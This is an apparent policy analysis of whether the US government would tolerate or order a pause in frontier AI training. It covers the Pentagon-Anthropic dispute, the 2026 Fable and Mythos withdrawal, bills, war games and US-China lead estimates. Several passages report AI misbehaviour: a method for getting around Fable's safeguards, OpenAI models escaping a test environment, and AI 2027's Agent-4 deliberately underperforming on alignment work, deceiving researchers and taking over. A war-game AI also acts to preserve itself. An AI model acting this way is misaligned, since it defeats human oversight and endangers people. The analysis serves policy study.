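Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about what the military could do with finished models. In the negotiations that Lin describes, the department didn't ask Anthropic to train its next model faster, and Anthropic didn't propose to slow down. The dispute is therefore direct evidence only about limits on use, which affect the military differently from a halt in training.

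| What a supplier does | What happens to the models the military already has |
|---|---|
| Forbids certain uses | They keep working, but the contract bars those uses |
| Withdraws its models | The department has to replace them |
| Stops training its next model | They keep working but fall behind its rivals' models |
| Joins a halt by all American companies | They keep working but may fall behind foreign models |

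Katsas's worry about models shutting down wouldn't apply to a halt in training, but a halt might still leave users with a model's faults for longer. According to the district court record, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it.

There is still a case that a department that resists a supplier's limits would also resist a pause in the supplier's development of better models. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto, and a company that paused would also be making a decision that affected the military without its consent. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or set conditions on important technology can be an operational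 risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. An official could stretch that argument to cover a company that held back its next model.

The appeals court's ruling might make this easier. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about what they may do. A cautious company might give up a pause that the Pentagon would have tolerated.

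However, the administration doesn't seem to object to limits as such. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a few weeks. Hegseth's complaint was about who sets the limits, so it wouldn't apply to a pause that the president ordered or approved.

Michael came closest to saying how the Pentagon would treat a supplier that paused. In September he asked what would have happened if the department's only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". His solution was to have several suppliers. Under that approach, a company could still pause alone, but it would lose business.

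The same approach wouldn't help the Pentagon if every American company paused together, since none would have a newer model to offer. That kind of pause could last longest, but the Pentagon would also have the most reason to object to it, unless China had stopped too.

The risk to a company that paused might also depend on how it explained the pause. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". If Lin is right about the motive, a company that paused quietly to fix a technical problem would run less risk than one that paused while accusing the military of recklessness. But a quiet pause would be less likely to persuade other companies to join.

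On balance, the dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon will punish a supplier that openly defies it, but fairly weak evidence that it would try to stop a company from pausing its research. The Pentagon would probably object to a pause, for the reasons its officials have given when asked about a slowdown. The dispute shows how much it can harm a company when it objects strongly.

### The understaffed responsible-AI office

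The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is one place where the department's own experts might find a reason to pause, but it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in October that the staff shortage had hindered the division's work. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 responsible-AI plan were unfinished, according to Oliverio. The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had interfered.

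The shortage matters more now that the Pentagon has so many suppliers. If each of the eight companies on the most secure networks released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have 32 models a year to check, and it wants the latest ones in service within 30 days. The division doesn't have to do all the testing, since other Pentagon staff and cloud companies also evaluate models before the military uses them. But Kane and Chaudhry report that the department hasn't expanded its evaluation capacity to match the number of suppliers. A presidential memorandum in June called for AI that is reliable and controllable, but it neither named an office to ensure this nor provided money for the work.

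The department has also changed what it means by responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that Hegseth's January strategy defines the term to include using models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, a standard that Anthropic's two limits would not meet.

Warnings may also have to pass through another layer of management. The head of the Pentagon's AI office, which contains the division, used to report to the deputy secretary of defense but has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025. An employee who concluded that a new model was too dangerous to use would probably have to convince Michael, the under secretary, who wrote the case against Anthropic.

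## When the US government held models back in 2026

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that security officials would resist a pause, but the same administration held AI models back. In June 2026 it assigned an intelligence agency to decide which models had dangerous hacking abilities, made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of its own. It did this in less than four weeks, without a new law, under a president who had campaigned on repealing his predecessor's AI order. These measures are the strongest evidence that security bodies can restrain AI companies.

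How much the 2026 restrictions reveal about a pause depends on whether officials limited the release of finished models or the development of new ones. It also matters whether officials feared that people would misuse AI or that AI would escape human control, and whether rival developers faced the same limits.

### The June 2 order

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and could also work out how to exploit them, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review system with these steps:

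1. Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting White House and other security officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
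5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Companies take part voluntarily. The order states that it creates no mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing models, and Just Security argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute. The original draft allowed for up to 90 days of early access, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE. Even the full 90 days would have delayed only a model's release, not its development.

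Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Days after the order, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

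The NSA also wants these models for its own work. Early access lets the agency check a model for danger and use it before almost anyone else. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum promising national security staff the most capable models "without delay" (Ondrejka, 2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*). An official could support both documents without wanting AI development to slow down at all.

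The review also has no start date for a model that a company keeps for its own research, because the 30 days count back from the date when a developer plans to share the model with partners. This gap matters for a pause because a model that helps to build its successor can be dangerous before any customer uses it. The America First Policy Institute proposes to close the gap by requiring companies to disclose any system that matches or beats their best, whatever its stage of development. Officials would then know about such models sooner, but they would still need some power to act on the information.

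### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

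The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it needs a license to export something, effective immediately. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

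The legal basis was weak. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who use Fable over the internet never see its weights or code, so it is hard to call their access a release. Regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered all foreigners. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, but that power doesn't settle whether access counts as an export.

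Commerce's best defense is probably that access to a model gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. However, the rule on releases to foreigners exempts ordinary compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A legal technology company sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A court would have more time to block a halt that lasted several months.

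Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about whether there was a danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that this method could make a cyberweapon work. According to Sacks, the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was judging its own product, but if its claim is right, the skill that worried Commerce was already available from a Chinese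 developer.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models and significant computing power for testing them. Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. In his announcement, which appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them. Fable returned on July 1, after about 19 days.

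If the officials really feared a cyberattack, they were very cautious, since they withdrew a product over what may have been a minor flaw. Anthropic says it had deployed that product to hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If the officials mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, we can learn little from the episode about how they would treat a dangerous model from a company they liked.

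### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's experience two weeks later is some evidence that the caution was real, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. On June 26 the company released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked it to start this way. The administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had raised concerns, and reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

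OpenAI had judged its strongest GPT-5.6 model to be below its own "critical" level for cyber risk. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. The officials were therefore more cautious than the developer, at least about the first few weeks. OpenAI complied, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

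No law required OpenAI to wait, but Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It contends that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, again describes a de facto licensing system. It notes that outsiders still didn't know which models the government's framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

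Licensing is a fair description of how companies got permission to release models that summer. But holds of 12 and 19 days are probably too short to discourage companies from developing new models, since a company that spends months building one would lose only a few weeks of sales.

### The accord and the intelligence director's task force

On September 29, AI companies made voluntary safety commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because Trump had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In October, the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

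The task force then set dates for carrying out the accord. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These commitments come closer than the June measures to what a pause would need. Six companies face the same deadlines, so none of them has to worry that acting first will help the others. Safety teams and auditors could also examine a model during development for signs that it was deceiving its testers. But the deadlines don't give an auditor the power to stop a training run. If an auditor found a serious problem, the company would still decide what to do about it, unless the standards due in January change that.

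Clayton's role also shows that intelligence officials can promote both safety checks and faster adoption. It is hard to predict how strict he will be, because the companies haven't yet had to meet any of the deadlines.

### Limits on release and limits on development

| Measure | What officials limited | Main worry | Whether other developers faced the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Release, by up to 30 days if the developer agrees | Misuse in cyberattacks | US developers can all take part |
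| June 12 export controls | Release, and use by Anthropic's foreign staff | Misuse in cyberattacks | No |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Release, for 12 days | Misuse in cyberattacks | No |
| Accord deadlines | Neither | Possibly both misuse and loss of control | Six US companies |

None of these measures applied to Chinese developers or required a company to train more slowly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. By that definition, the government did not pace AI development in 2026.

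A short hold on a release probably frees little computing power for training. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research and training and 40% to serve customers. If the government withdraws a model that was using a quarter of the serving chips, and the company moves them all to training, its training capacity rises by a sixth. Over 19 days, that adds about three extra days' worth of training. Anthropic probably gained less, because many customers presumably switched to its older models, which also need chips.

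Safety work before a release can slow development, though perhaps only slightly. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older type of AI chip, to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. A thousand of these chips could do that work in about a month, which is very little computing for a frontier developer. Moving staff to safety work may slow development more. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams, some of whom might otherwise have helped build its next model.

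The June 12 letter did affect development in one way, by keeping Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Export law could slow an American company a lot if it kept foreign staff away from model weights for months, but it would slow safety research too. It would not affect a training run that only American staff worked on in an American data center.

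Under a release restriction, the leader keeps advancing, so none of its lead is used for safety. The restriction might lengthen the lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer answers from American models to train on. If holding a model back for a month set the nearest Chinese developer back by half a month, an eight-month lead would become eight and a half months. But RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that such limits threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad. Both effects were presumably small over 12 or 19 days.

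Release restrictions also fit a security agency's usual aims. If the NSA has a powerful hacking model and foreign governments don't, the United States is safer from attack and has an advantage over them. A halt in training would force officials to choose between caution and staying ahead. So their willingness to restrict Fable is weak evidence that they would stop a training run, even if they acted in good faith.

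The Center for AI Safety is more optimistic. Its newsletter suggests that a government willing to block models over their hacking abilities could also prohibit other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI development. Officials did show that they can act within days and that a company will obey. But to prohibit such activities, they would need a different legal power, and they would need to worry about what happens inside the company. Two days before the June 12 letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The June order and the export controls addressed only cyber risks. Limiting customers' access wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking out of a test environment that summer, because this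 happened during OpenAI's own testing.

Anthropic, a company, made the clearest decision to delay development. In November, Amodei announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic made both decisions because neither alone would have held up both training and release.

### The bill that would limit how fast capabilities grow

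Three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), only the SAFE AI Act would directly let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, who announced it in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Of the other two, the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

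Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or what companies put into developing frontier models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would thus give the strongest power over development to a civilian office that administration officials had reportedly told to stop publishing its evaluations.

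Writing a workable limit would be difficult. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows how pacing would work, and worries that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one. A limit on computing power is the easiest to check, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, discussing what should trigger a review, explains that more efficient algorithms make computing thresholds less effective. A company whose computing power was held constant could still do twice as much each year if its algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Later stages of training can also make a model much more capable with little extra computing. A direct limit on capabilities would avoid these problems, but only if officials had tests that companies couldn't easily outgrow or game.

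Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. But the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to order a halt. The government could therefore act early to stop one dangerous project, though it would have to wait to slow the whole industry steadily.

### Favoritism and secrecy

A government that can hold back AI models can use that power to favor some companies over others, and the treatment of Anthropic gives critics good reason to worry about this. The Pentagon was already fighting the company in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order. The think tank CEPA objects that officials had reviewed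 Fable before its launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it is hard to tell whether safety or hostility drove it.

The best evidence against favoritism is that officials also delayed GPT-5.6 and restored Anthropic's models after the company improved its safeguards. An administration that wanted to ruin Anthropic could have kept the controls longer. Even the Center for American Progress, one of the strongest critics, accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries more about what the system would allow, such as giving one political party early access before an election or holding back a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The available evidence doesn't establish why officials acted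 as they did, but they clearly didn't hold companies to the same standard.

Unequal treatment would be especially damaging to a pause. If the government stopped one company's training for two months, that company's nearest American rival could catch up while the US lead over China stayed about the same. Companies that expected this would have a reason to hide problems from the government. They might also hesitate to report a flaw in a partner's model, since Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of a model made by a company in which Amazon is a major investor.

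Secrecy makes favoritism harder to detect. The June 12 letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it, and Anthropic says the letter didn't explain the specific concern. The administration reportedly finished the framework required by the June order in early August but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing over a request for information about the framework. The government has legitimate reasons to keep the cyber tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on tests it had seen. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the rules on which companies take part, how long a review lasts and who can appeal.

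A secret halt would also do little to persuade China to stop, because China couldn't tell whether the United States had ended the training run or moved it into a classified program.

Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Court review might delay a pause or end it early. A law could reduce that problem by letting an order take effect immediately and requiring a judge to review it within a few weeks. That would have been soon enough to test the government's case against Fable.

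## What war games and written scenarios show

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop the training of a frontier model, but people have rehearsed the decision in war games, also called policy exercises or tabletop exercises. Players take the roles of officials, executives or foreign governments and respond to an invented crisis over several turns, while a facilitator tells them what happens as a result. The method suits decisions with very high stakes and no precedent, because players raise considerations that an analyst working alone might miss.

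### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a board game about an AI race. It usually takes four to five hours and has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They found that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold.

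Government players who fall behind sometimes turn to force, according to Axios. Players who are ahead can also provoke it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that the ban had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players chose the ban, but the game's designers and moderator decided how much it raised the risk of war. The game is therefore better evidence that people playing officials impose export controls early than that such controls would start a war.

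Facilitators' experience is useful for spotting patterns, but it isn't a systematic record of every game. The 43 games therefore don't provide a reliable estimate of how often pauses or government takeovers happen, or how long a pause typically lasts.

### RAND's simulated security council

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises take only two hours. Ten to 16 people usually play the president's senior security advisers and respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

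*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, the players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because it believes it has already built AGI. Players often recommended increasing investment, loosening energy rules and giving AI labs access to sensitive government data. Their main ideas for dealing with companies involved partnership rather than ownership.

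The players disagreed about how hard to race. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All of them were advising on national security, so their beliefs about AI seem to have mattered more than that role.

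A second RAND report, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which begins with a danger instead of a race. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

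If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before any Chinese move on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard. Officials who mistook an AI accident for a Chinese attack could mobilize against the country whose help they most needed. Intelligence agencies could prevent that mistake, so their involvement might make a joint halt more likely in this kind of crisis.

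In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government had little ability to do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether companies could switch them off in time. Shutting down infected machines is different from halting the training of new models. But the players also thought it was worth isolating suspect data centers regardless of who was to blame, which would interrupt any training inside them.

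These exercises can't show how long a pause would last. The players only make recommendations, and the game ends soon afterward. In Robot Insurgency, about one week passes between the two turns, so even a group that stopped all AI development wouldn't have to defend its decision six months later, with a rival catching up.

### Exercises reported in 2026

RAND's later work suggests that officials might resist restricting AI even after a disaster. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. One of the main issues remained whether to restrict AI models or focus on the groups seeking weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance, which wouldn't slow AI development.

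The exercises most relevant to state ownership took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials in each country play cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. To act against the company, which was a national asset, the ministers would have had to admit a failure and accept political and economic damage.

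This difficulty would be greater for a government that owned its leading AI project. It could legally stop the project, but it would also have to explain why it had spent so much on something dangerous. Shamir and colleagues also point out that public money can give a government leverage to demand information from a developer. Without that information, the players had to rely on the company's own account of the risks.

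In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so the government lost its leverage over the first company. A government that pauses its own national champion would have the same problem if a rival not bound by the pause published its model's weights.

### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs games in which the AI is also a player. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen people, whose roles included the US president, the White House chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at a pace the designers had set in advance. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to set its values, which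 were such that it would protect itself even at humanity's expense.

In another of the group's games, the designers gave the United States a president who was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expected. That president led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily when the designers gave these qualities to China's leaders instead. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't want to stop, and it couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its proposal.

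The designers chose a president who wanted to pause, so the pause in the first game isn't evidence that a real one is more likely. The comparison between the games is more informative, and suggests the leader's willingness to stop matters much more than the follower's. But two games are very few, and Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese side could have been bolder. The second game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate.

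### *AI 2027* as a worked story

About 25 tabletop exercises helped shape the group's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). The scenario is detailed enough to show where a decision to pause could go wrong, but it is fiction and provides no data on what officials do.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer. The president considers nationalizing the company but decides against it. OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon soon requires security clearances, and some employees sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions because they might become whistleblowers.

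By August, officials have plans to bomb Chinese data centers and to give other American companies' computers to OpenBrain. A much smaller group plans what to do if an AI escapes control. Diplomats consider a treaty under which both countries could halt research, but their colleagues prefer to increase the American lead, and China's approaches produce no agreement.

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. It gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. The researchers want to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. The public and Congress learn of the problem only through a leaked memo. The government then sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide what to do.

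The story divides at the committee's vote.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| What the committee knows | Strong warning signs, no proof, a rival two months behind | The same |
| Decision | Keep using Agent-4, by six votes to four | Slow down and investigate |
| Lead given up for safety | Almost none | Most or all of the two months |
| What researchers achieve | Quick fixes that hide the problem | Proof that Agent-4 is deceptive, and safer replacements |
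| Outcome | AI systems take over | A small group of people stays in control |

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, two committee members could have reversed the result by changing their votes. But for its slowdown ending, *AI 2027* also assumes that researchers can prove Agent-4 is deceptive and build a trustworthy successor in a few months. If that work took two years, slowing down would have used up the lead without solving the problem.

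The slowdown ending also depends on the assumption that the government transfers other American companies' chips to OpenBrain. The transfer raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%, so the United States can use up its lead and still expect to move faster afterward. The scenario illustrates Forethought's point that pooling chips could allow a longer pause, though the same transfer would also have let OpenBrain race faster if the committee had voted the other way.

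The committee may have had more time than it thought. "Two months behind" could mean that DeepCent was where OpenBrain had been two months earlier. In August, DeepCent was moving at only half OpenBrain's pace, so if OpenBrain paused and DeepCent never sped up, DeepCent would take about four months to catch up. It would probably speed up as its own AI improved, so OpenBrain's lead would have lasted between two and four months during a pause.

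Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point, so they chose its good outcome in advance. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) describes the race ending as the only realistic path and the slowdown ending as dependent on "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer slowing down to racing, but don't recommend either ending as a plan.

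In July 2025 they also pushed back their median forecast for AI that can do all of a top company's coding by a year and a half. In November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later even at publication. In December they corrected a graph of AI progress. A later date would give governments more time to prepare, but not necessarily a longer lead when the crisis came.

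Events also departed from the story in June 2026, when the government made a leading company withdraw two models. In the story, the main change in Washington's dealings with OpenBrain in late 2026 is that the Pentagon buys more from it. The story's officials may be too passive, at least about finished models.

### The designers' assumptions and the guest list

Designers can make a pause look easy or hopeless through the assumptions they build into a game or scenario. In one scenario from CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI reaches its technical limits without becoming generally intelligent, so there is little to pause. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts with a four-way race instead of one clear leader, which would leave any single developer with less lead time to give up for a pause. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*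 (2025) introduces eight scenarios, one of which has the world halt AGI after a malfunction, but this doesn't mean the chance of a halt is one in eight.

Writing a scenario can still improve a plan. The AI Futures Project argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal helps. A promise to pause once there is clear evidence of danger fails this way in *AI 2027*, because the evidence never becomes clear before the vote. A better plan would specify who makes the decision if the evidence is ambiguous, and what happens while they investigate.

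The choice of players matters as much as the scenario. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts. One run consisted entirely of officials, and another had only one. Smith and colleagues looked for officials whose agencies dealt with AI or national security, and invited people who had shown an interest in AI. Some of the work's philanthropic funding came from donors known for their concern about AI risk, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

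Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of players who fear losing control of AI would recommend a halt, and 10% of the others would. If 60% of the players have that fear, 58% of the group will recommend a halt. If only 20% have it, the figure falls to 26%. Two groups playing the same scenario would then reach opposite majority recommendations because of who was in them.

A war game wouldn't show how often real officials would halt AI development, even if all the players were serving officials. Players don't face Congress, risk losing an election or answer for a rival's breakthrough, so they may be more willing to recommend a halt than they would be in office. They may also be more willing to race, since nobody dies if they are wrong.

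An exercise could test the dispute about states and firms more directly. Its designers could give the same warning to groups of security officials and groups of company executives, randomly assign each group a lead of two to eight months, and have it decide every month whether to continue its pause. The results would show whether officials and executives give up different shares of the same lead, though they still wouldn't predict what a president would do.

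## Estimates of the time a pause could last

The size of the lead is a better guide to how many months a pause could last than war games are. Researchers estimate the lead by comparing when different developers' models reached the same level of performance.

### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The newest models in the comparison came out in December 2025.

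The American companies are also close to each other on the same scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Google passed that score about three and a half months later, and Anthropic practically matched it within the same month. This is only one case, but it fits Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wrote this in November 2026, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

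The estimated gap in months between the leader and the follower depends partly on the method, because developers release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three methods and prefers the last. An analyst can find the leader's earlier model that scored closest above the follower's, find the one that scored closest below it, or fit a smooth line to each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

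Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, scored 145 on Epoch AI's index. The American models just above and just below that score were both about seven months older. However, Kimi was only about five points behind the best American model then on sale. Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points equals about four and a half months of progress. Kimi's score has a margin of error of about two points, or nearly two months, either way.

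Estimates from 2026 don't clearly show whether the gap is shrinking. Epoch AI found that from January the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones on average. But the gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the earlier rate. Either the frontier was moving faster in 2026 or the two calculations aren't comparable. In November, Dan Wang estimated in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months.

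Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index had found near parity, with a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. A gap that small can still represent several months of progress. On Epoch's scale, 2.7% of 150 is about four points, or three and a half months of progress. Stanford uses a different scale, so this conversion is only an illustration.

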